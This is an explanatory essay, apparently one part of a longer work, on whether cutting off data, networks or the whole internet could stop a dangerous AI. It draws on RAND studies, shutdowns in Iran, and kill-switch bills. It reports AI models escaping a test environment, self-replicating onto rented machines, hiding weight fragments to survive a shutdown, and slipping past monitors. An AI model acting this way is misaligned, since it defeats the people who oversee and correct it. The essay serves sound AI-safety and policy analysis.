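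A small group of very large networks, known as Tier 1 networks, can reach every internet address by exchanging traffic with one another for free. Vermeer estimates that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their route announcements at once. But no official list of these networks exists, and most are probably based outside the United States, so the US government would have to take control of companies in many countries at the same moment. Monitoring systems would also detect the change and might reverse it automatically.

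A more secure version of BGP uses certificates to confirm announcements. Those certificates depend on five regional registries, so a government would have fewer organisations to control. However, few networks use this version. In a 2022 survey of operators who had signed up to a routing-security scheme, only 15% had even reviewed or tested the more secure BGP.

### Thirteen root servers

The name system, DNS, is hierarchical. When a program looks up a supplier's .com address, a server called a resolver handles the lookup. If the resolver has nothing saved, it first contacts a root server, which directs it to the .com servers, and those direct it to the supplier's own entry.

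Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers the root servers the most manageable of the three targets. But the 13 servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and a shutdown would have to reach all of them.

Domain-name lookups wouldn't stop immediately either, because resolvers save the answers they get. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. The root's entries for domains such as .com are normally valid for two days, so if resolvers had saved them at random times, half would have expired after one day and all after two. His estimate is therefore only slightly early. Some network administrators also keep a full copy of the root's list. Vermeer doubts that losing domain names would stop a capable AI, because the names exist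 for people's convenience.

One branch of this system failed on 5 May 2026. DENIC, the registry for Germany's .de domain, began issuing invalid signatures while replacing the cryptographic keys that prove its entries are genuine. Resolvers that check signatures then rejected the .de entries, Ohlsen reports. German websites became unreachable and emails bounced, although the websites' servers were working and names outside .de were unaffected. Vermeer left this kind of failure out of his analysis because he thought too few networks used signatures. The German failure suggests that signatures now matter more than he assumed.

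### A thousand exchanges and six hundred cables

The third target is the hardware. Networks pass traffic directly to each other at exchange points, where they plug into shared equipment. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 active exchanges and more than 600 existing and planned undersea cables. Undersea cables carry over 99% of internet traffic between continents.

Suppose that teams around the world tried to disable 1,000 exchanges and 600 cables, and that each attempt had a 99% chance of success. On average, 16 would survive. The chance that none would is

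0.99¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or one in ten million, if the attempts are independent. That still leaves out satellites, connections within countries, and the private cables that large technology companies have built for themselves. Vermeer judges a complete physical disconnection impossible on any timescale that would be useful in such an emergency. Even an incomplete attempt would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries.

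Heavy disruption is much easier, because traffic is concentrated. A handful of exchanges, in cities such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, carry a disproportionate share. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest, together with key groups of cables, would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. He also cites a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70% of all traffic passed through the data centres of one county in Virginia. That range is wide and ten years old, so it shows little more than that traffic is concentrated.

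Damage to a single cable can cut off most of a country's internet traffic without stopping all of it. When the West Africa Cable System failed at the start of January 2026, traffic in the Republic of Congo fell to 82% below the expected level, according to Cloudflare. The national operator said it had activated backups. Traffic returned to normal after two and a half days.

### Governments that cut off their own countries

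Nobody has tried to shut down the whole internet, but governments often shut down parts of it. Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026) cites 313 documented shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025. Many are short and routine. Between 13 and 23 April 2026, Sudan switched off the internet ten times, for about three and a half hours each time, to prevent cheating in school exams.

Cloudflare measured the traffic during several longer shutdowns in 2026, and an earlier Cloudflare review covers Tanzania.

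| Country | Start | Length | Traffic compared with normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanzania | 29 October 2025 | About 26 hours | Down more than 90% |
| Iran | 8 January 2026 | 17 to 20 days, depending on the source | Near zero |
| Uganda | 13 January 2026 | Four days, then partial access | Near zero |
| Iran | 28 February 2026 | 88 days | Well under 1% |
| Republic of Congo | 15 March 2026 | About 60 hours | Near zero |

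Nearly all of Iran's international internet traffic passes through a gateway that a state company runs. No government has that kind of control over the whole world's traffic. According to the reconstruction in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), traffic in the first shutdown began to fall sharply at 16:30 GMT on 8 January and had almost stopped by 18:45, so the cut took over two hours even with central control.

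In the 2026 shutdown, the gateway company left most routes in place and discarded the data that arrived. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compares this shutdown with earlier ones. In 2019, the share of Iran's address blocks that networks announced to the world fell from 85% to 55%, which means the company had withdrawn many routes. In 2026, the share stayed above 80% throughout, so a monitor that followed only route announcements would have shown Iran as connected.

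Iran's government controlled the gateway for 88 days and still didn't reduce traffic to zero, which supports Vermeer's view that a complete cutoff is difficult. But his pessimism about speed applies to one country acting alone against the whole world. A government with as much control over its own networks as Iran's needs only hours to cut them off, and many governments doing this on the same day would cut off far more than the United States could by itself. Vermeer similarly recommends that countries plan together before a crisis.

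### What was left in Iran

At the lowest sustained level, in late March and early April, internet scans found about 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian machines, just over 1% of the 935,000 found before the shutdowns. Most of those still visible belonged to infrastructure such as mobile networks, hosting companies and the state's own backbone. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found almost no universities among them.

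Some of the machines that stayed visible had never been behind the gateway. The study lists, by network, about 7,150 machines that were visible on nearly every day of that period. About 1,650 of them, or 23%, were in networks whose traffic reached the world almost entirely through foreign companies. They counted as Iranian because location databases placed them in Iran. The gateway had therefore blocked a larger share of what it could block than one would infer from the 1% figure.

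The recovery was even harder to measure. After each shutdown, scans seemed to show 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested the addresses and found that a device at the gateway was sending fake replies, some of them for addresses that no machine can have. These replies accounted for most of about three million apparent machines. Anyone who checks whether a system is offline by messaging it and waiting for an answer can make the same mistake.

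A network that loses 99% of its traffic can lose a much smaller share of its useful information, because most traffic is video and other bulky material. An agent that works with text needs very little data. During Uganda's shutdown, traffic at the country's main exchange fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. One gigabit is 125 million bytes, so if a stock query and its reply take 2,000 bytes together, the remaining capacity could carry over 60,000 such pairs every second. The agent can use that capacity only if its own connection is among the few that survive.

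In Iran, the government determined how completely a system was cut off. SBS News' *'An old move'* (2026) reports that a domestic network gave people some basic services and state-controlled news during the second shutdown, although the authorities had cut that network too in the first days of the January shutdown. While the domestic network was up, an AI system on a server in Tehran could have kept running and received data from inside the country, but almost none from outside. Foreign systems like ChatGPT kept running, but most of their Iranian users lost access.

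The government could also make exceptions. When it restored some access in late January, it allowed only chosen foreign services. Aceto and colleagues cite a list that includes ChatGPT and the programming site GitHub, so Iranians could reach an AI model abroad while other foreign services, such as newspapers, stayed blocked. During the second shutdown, selected businesses could buy a package called "Internet Pro", according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026).

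### Satellite links

Starlink, a division of the American company SpaceX, provides internet access from thousands of satellites in low orbit. Its traffic doesn't have to pass through Iran's gateway. The authorities had banned it, but during the January shutdown Reuters (2026) spoke to three people using it inside the country. One of them said border towns were largely unaffected. Alp Toker, who founded the monitoring group NetBlocks, described the service as "patchy, but still there". Some specialists suspected jamming.

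A jammer covers only the area around it, so a hostile government has to jam each place separately. It can also arrest people who own a dish. The satellite company has much more control because it can refuse service to a single terminal or a whole country. A shutdown that included satellites would need every satellite company to cooperate.

Only a "sliver of the population" in Iran had access to satellite links, according to Michigan Public's *There's an internet blackout in Iran* (2026), so the links did little to keep businesses running.

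### What a shutdown costs

Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) describes how Afghanistan's two days without internet in September 2025 grounded flights, interrupted banking and cut emergency communications in areas recovering from an earthquake. Filtering can do similar but less obvious damage. Blocking secure connections can disrupt companies' payment systems, login checks and email, according to the University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever*.

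NetBlocks estimated that the second shutdown had cost Iran over $2.6 billion after more than 70 days, ThePrint reports. That's about $37 million a day, the same figure the University of Melbourne quotes from NetBlocks for an earlier stage, so the total is probably a fixed daily rate multiplied by the number of days. This method would miss the damage that builds up as firms run out of money. An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 to $40 million a day and indirect losses at another $70 to $80 million, according to RFE/RL. Iran's communications ministry estimated losses of 5,000 billion tomans a day, but ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) notes that the basis for this number is unclear.

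The world economy is roughly 300 times the size of Iran's, so at NetBlocks' rate a worldwide shutdown would cost about $11 billion a day. The real cost would probably be much higher, because richer economies rely more on networks, and Iranian firms could still use a domestic network while the rest of the world kept working. People responding to the emergency would also have to coordinate without the internet.

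### People carry information too

When the gateway closed, some Iranians could still use landline phones. DW reports that callers first heard an automated message and had to enter a code, and that they suspected someone was listening. People without an internet connection heard news from others.

An AI system can also keep receiving some data after its network connections fail. If the clinic loses every connection but its agent runs on a local machine, the nurse can phone a supplier and type in that a vial costs €30 and delivery takes two days. At 40 six-character words a minute, she enters about four bytes a second. That is about 30 million times slower than the one gigabit per second left in Uganda, but it is enough for a price, a delivery date or the news that a supplier has closed.

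Analysts who give files to an air-gapped model carry information in the same way. But a person is a less predictable channel than a database. The nurse may mishear a price, leave out something she thinks is unimportant, or pass on a rumour, and the agent usually has no way to check.

People give the system information when they use it, even if they don't mean to. Suppose the nurse asks whether a vaccine is still safe after a night at 15 °C. The agent now has evidence that the fridge failed, even though the fridge's temperature sensor has been offline for a week. To remove this input, the clinic would have to stop asking the agent questions, which would leave little reason to keep the agent running.

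## Would cutting off its data stop a dangerous AI?

The argument for stopping a dangerous AI by disconnecting it is that an AI system needs data about the present, and people control the channels that supply it. This works for the clinic's agent. If it starts placing absurd orders, the manager can close its access to the stock table, the inbox and the suppliers' websites within minutes, which also leaves it unable to order.

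For the argument to work in general, four things have to be true:

- the system can't do serious harm without fresh data;
- the people who want to stop it control all its channels;
- they find out in time;
- they can bear to lose whatever else the cut breaks.

Whether these conditions hold depends largely on where the system runs and who runs it.

### Four places a dangerous AI could run

If a dangerous model runs only on the servers of the company that made it, the company can stop it by blocking all requests, because a hosted model computes only when a program sends it a request. Cutting off its input is then almost the same as cutting off its computing power, and the company doesn't have to track down individual data feeds. But the company has to discover the danger in time.

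In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). OpenAI could presumably have stopped the test at any point if it had known what the models were doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. After such an alert, staff must now pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

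Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten.

Now suppose that copies of the system run on machines rented from dozens of cloud companies under different names. Each company can disconnect the copies on its own machines but doesn't know where the others are. Every channel is still under human control, but no single person or organisation controls them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with agents that spread across organisations, where no party has the authority to shut them all down. The organisation that deployed the original agent may believe it has retired them all, while some continue to act in ways that others can trace back to it.

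An open-weight model on its owner's hardware is the easiest to stop if the owner wants to stop it. If the owner wants it to run, outsiders can cancel its accounts and disconnect the building from the internet, but the owner can still type in news or load files from a disk. The developer can't recall the weights, and the model can still do everything it could do offline.

Suppose a city's water company uses an AI system to run its pumps and valves. The company owns every sensor and could cut them all off in seconds, but the pumps would then run on old readings until a tank overflowed or ran dry. Handing the pumps to staff or a simpler controller first would be safer, but this works only if the staff still know how to run them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "slow capture" for the gradual loss of control as people come to depend on AI systems and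 their own skills fade.

The table shows what an input cut does in each case.

| Where the system runs | Perception | Action | Coordination between copies | Continued running | Where the argument fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company's servers | Stops | Stops, except for what it has already set in motion | Stops | The model sits idle, and the company can switch it off | People may find out too late |
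| Many rented machines | Stops only for copies that someone finds | Continues from the other copies | Continues among the other copies | Continues while someone pays the rent | Nobody controls all the channels |
| Its owner's hardware | Continues through whatever the owner supplies | Continues on local machines | Stops, unless people carry messages | Continues while there is power | The person in control wants it to run |
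| Infrastructure people need | Stops | Continues on old data | Stops between sites | Continues | People can't do without the service |

Only the first row comes close to what the simple argument promises.

### How copies could spread

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In it, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes considered AI agents that earn money and use it to get computers to copy themselves onto. They found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale. They estimated that agents taking 5% of the proceeds of one common kind of email fraud would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

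Models at the time were far from able to do this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that even GPT-5, a year later, succeeded only half the time on software tasks that take about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while replication was estimated to require completing tasks that last weeks. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and that AI systems had shown only in certain laboratory settings that they could persist. The Hugging Face breach came five months later, so that assessment may understate what current models can do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes copying that people start on purpose from copying that an agent starts by itself, and reports that agents have attempted the second kind in controlled tests.

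*The AI Risk Spectrum* also claims that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. That goes too far, because each copy still stops when its server stops. What matters is whether people remove copies faster than new ones appear. If the number of copies *N* grows by a share *g* each week, and people then find and remove a share *s* of them, the number after a week is

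*N* × (1 + *g*) × (1 − *s*)

The population of copies shrinks only if the share removed each week, *s*, is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the weekly growth rate. With 20% growth, people have to remove more than 16.7% of the copies every week.

Money limits the growth. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that an agent can fund itself only if its income covers computing, storage and the online services it uses. If a copy costs €1,500 a month to run and earns €1,000, it stops when its savings run out. Banks and payment companies can therefore slow the spread by freezing accounts, even if nobody knows where the copies are running.

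### What an internet shutdown is for

Vermeer's case for an internet shutdown, in his paper for RAND, is about this spread. The shutdown is meant to keep a rogue AI from copying itself further and to keep its copies from coordinating harmful actions. It would also cut off much of the AI's data, but that is a side effect, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

He also writes that a shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it. In the formula, a perfect shutdown reduces *g* to zero, but *s* still depends on the people looking for copies. If there are 10,000 copies and people remove 10% of those remaining each week, the expected number left falls below one after 88 weeks. At 50% a week, it takes 14 weeks. The shutdown could also slow the search, because the searchers would lose the internet too.

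Besides the shutdown, which he expects to do great damage and probably not to work fully, Vermeer examined two other emergency measures.

One is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The explosions would send out electromagnetic pulses, which create high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength, a pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. However, a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and large computing centres may have similar protection. By Vermeer's estimate, one explosion produces a strong enough field over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take

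15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150

explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses might also wreck power grids while shielded computers survived, which would leave people less able to fight the AI than before. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

The other measure is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, which would lower *g*. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies, which would raise *s*. The hunter/killer could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it had broken into.

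Both kinds of program could get out of control. Limits strict enough to keep a hunter safe might make it too weak to defeat a rogue AI, and the rogue AI could discover an off switch in the vermin and use it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but they are highly speculative. They would also have to spread over networks, so a government that also planned to shut down the internet would have to release them first, as he suggests.

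Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to stop a rogue AI reliably once it has spread around the world, so preventing that situation matters most. He considered only measures with global reach. He deliberately left out local ones, such as isolating parts of a network or cutting power to data centres, and wrote that these are probably critical to an overall strategy. He considers cutting power to a group of data centres, or even a region, a better option than a nuclear pulse when the targets are known. His paper is therefore evidence against a last-minute global cutoff, but little evidence against unplugging a dangerous system while it is still in one place.

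### What a rogue AI needs besides data

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, starts from what an AI system needs to survive, which he lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and the power supply. Data feeds aren't on the list, although cutting the networks would close many of them.

These needs are real weaknesses, but some would stop a system much sooner than others. A data centre that loses outside power stops when its batteries and generators run out, and generators often have fuel for only a day or two without new deliveries. Hardware takes much longer to wear out. If 5% of the remaining machines failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be working after 13 years. A system that depends on human suppliers is vulnerable for as long as it needs them, but only if they know they are supplying it.

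Cutting off a rogue AI's data would do the most damage to long campaigns against people who fight back. An AI committing fraud needs to know which victims replied and whether the money arrived, and one trying to stay hidden needs to know whether the search is getting closer. Without that data, it could not see the effects of its own actions, and its knowledge of its opponents would become less accurate every time they did something new.

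Other harm needs no steering once it has started. A leaked password stays leaked, a deleted record stays deleted, and a message that persuades someone to do something dangerous continues to work after its sender goes silent. Suppose a system takes ten actions, each with a 30% chance of serious harm, and then loses all its inputs. The chance that at least one of them causes serious harm is still

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

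if the actions are independent and nobody intervenes.

A system could also prepare for the cut. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a rogue AI hides pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the news suggests the emergency is ending, the program reassembles the AI. A network cut would keep the program dormant by blocking the news, but restoring the network would restore its access. If the number of copies grew by 20% a week, one surviving copy would become 10,000 in about a year. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions, though he admits this could be very hard.

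Cutting off data works much better when no system is trying to resist it. For example, hundreds of trading agents could cause a crash without any of them being hostile, if each sells in response to the price drops caused by the others' selling. Pausing both the price feed and the trading would break this loop, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents like this, and adds that a breaker that fails should leave the systems disconnected. That is sensible for trading agents but would be dangerous for water pumps.

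### Knowing whom to disconnect

In 2025, RAND ran four exercises in which participants played members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, "Robot Insurgency", which begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computers.

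All four groups had trouble deciding how to respond before they knew who the attacker was. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. But they wanted China's help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They didn't think the United States could do both. They found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

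The exercises show how much depends on knowing who the attacker is. The designers withheld the attacker's identity on purpose, so the results aren't evidence of how hard it would be to identify a real one.

Even after learning that it was an AI, participants didn't know what to unplug. They asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure and for ways to shut down particular machines without shutting down all of them. Some wanted off switches physically built into robots and vehicles, because an attacker might already control the software. One group pointed out the AI had probably compromised the phone and data networks they would need to organise a response. Two groups discussed whether to ask the public to destroy suspect machines, but neither could agree.

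In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Open models make detection harder because people can run and modify them with little oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, and by level 5 few options for containment remain. The institute also ran two exercises and found that policymakers knew little about the possible consequences.

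A threshold has to allow for false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *q* the chance that a cut would then prevent the harm, *H* the size of that harm and *C* the cost of the cut. The cut is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*

With *p* = 50% and *q* = 20%, a cutoff is worth doing only if the harm is more than ten times the cost. At $11 billion a day, the low estimate based on Iran's losses, a two-week worldwide internet shutdown would cost $154 billion, so it would make sense only if the harm exceeded $1.54 trillion. Cancelling one agent's accounts might cost a business €500, so with the same odds it would be worth doing to prevent harm above €5,000.

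Gruetzemacher suggests a simpler rule, which is to take a measure when the incident would do about as much damage as the measure itself. That rule leads to action too easily when the alarm may be false or the measure may fail. His argument for food reserves and backup power is stronger, because they reduce *C* and make leaders more willing to act. Without them, people who depend on the same networks as the AI would suffer most of the harm.

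### Kill switches

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, companies would have to be able to block new requests, close accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual abilities and turn the model off. Possible triggers include sabotage of a shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

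These powers suit a model that runs on one company's servers. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year, and it exempts personal and academic use. A company that receives an order can't switch off a stolen copy on somebody else's machine or a model that someone runs at home. The bill would also let officials require a company to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

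The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach, the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The breach began in an internal test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in committee.

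John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a US Senate bill, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that on 16 September 2026 Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to fast-track the bill. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His question is fair, because patients could be harmed if such software suddenly stopped.

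Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told *Reason* that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Thierer is probably right about speed if officials have to consult one another before issuing an order. But the bill would also require companies to have the switch ready beforehand, and they could use it without an order. Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

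Some companies already sell more limited switches. According to Axios, Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, and it blocks the credentials an agent needs. This is close to simply cutting off a system's data, and it would suit the clinic. It wouldn't stop a copy elsewhere that had opened its own accounts.

A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, could reach further by requiring AI chips to have a valid licence to work. A chip without one would stop computing wherever it was. If licences expired regularly, authorities could stop a chip by not renewing its licence. This would cut off computing power, so it would work on both rented and private hardware, whatever data the system still had. Countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in all such chips,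 and engineers would have to harden it against tampering. Chips sold before then could run an open-weight model for years without a licence.
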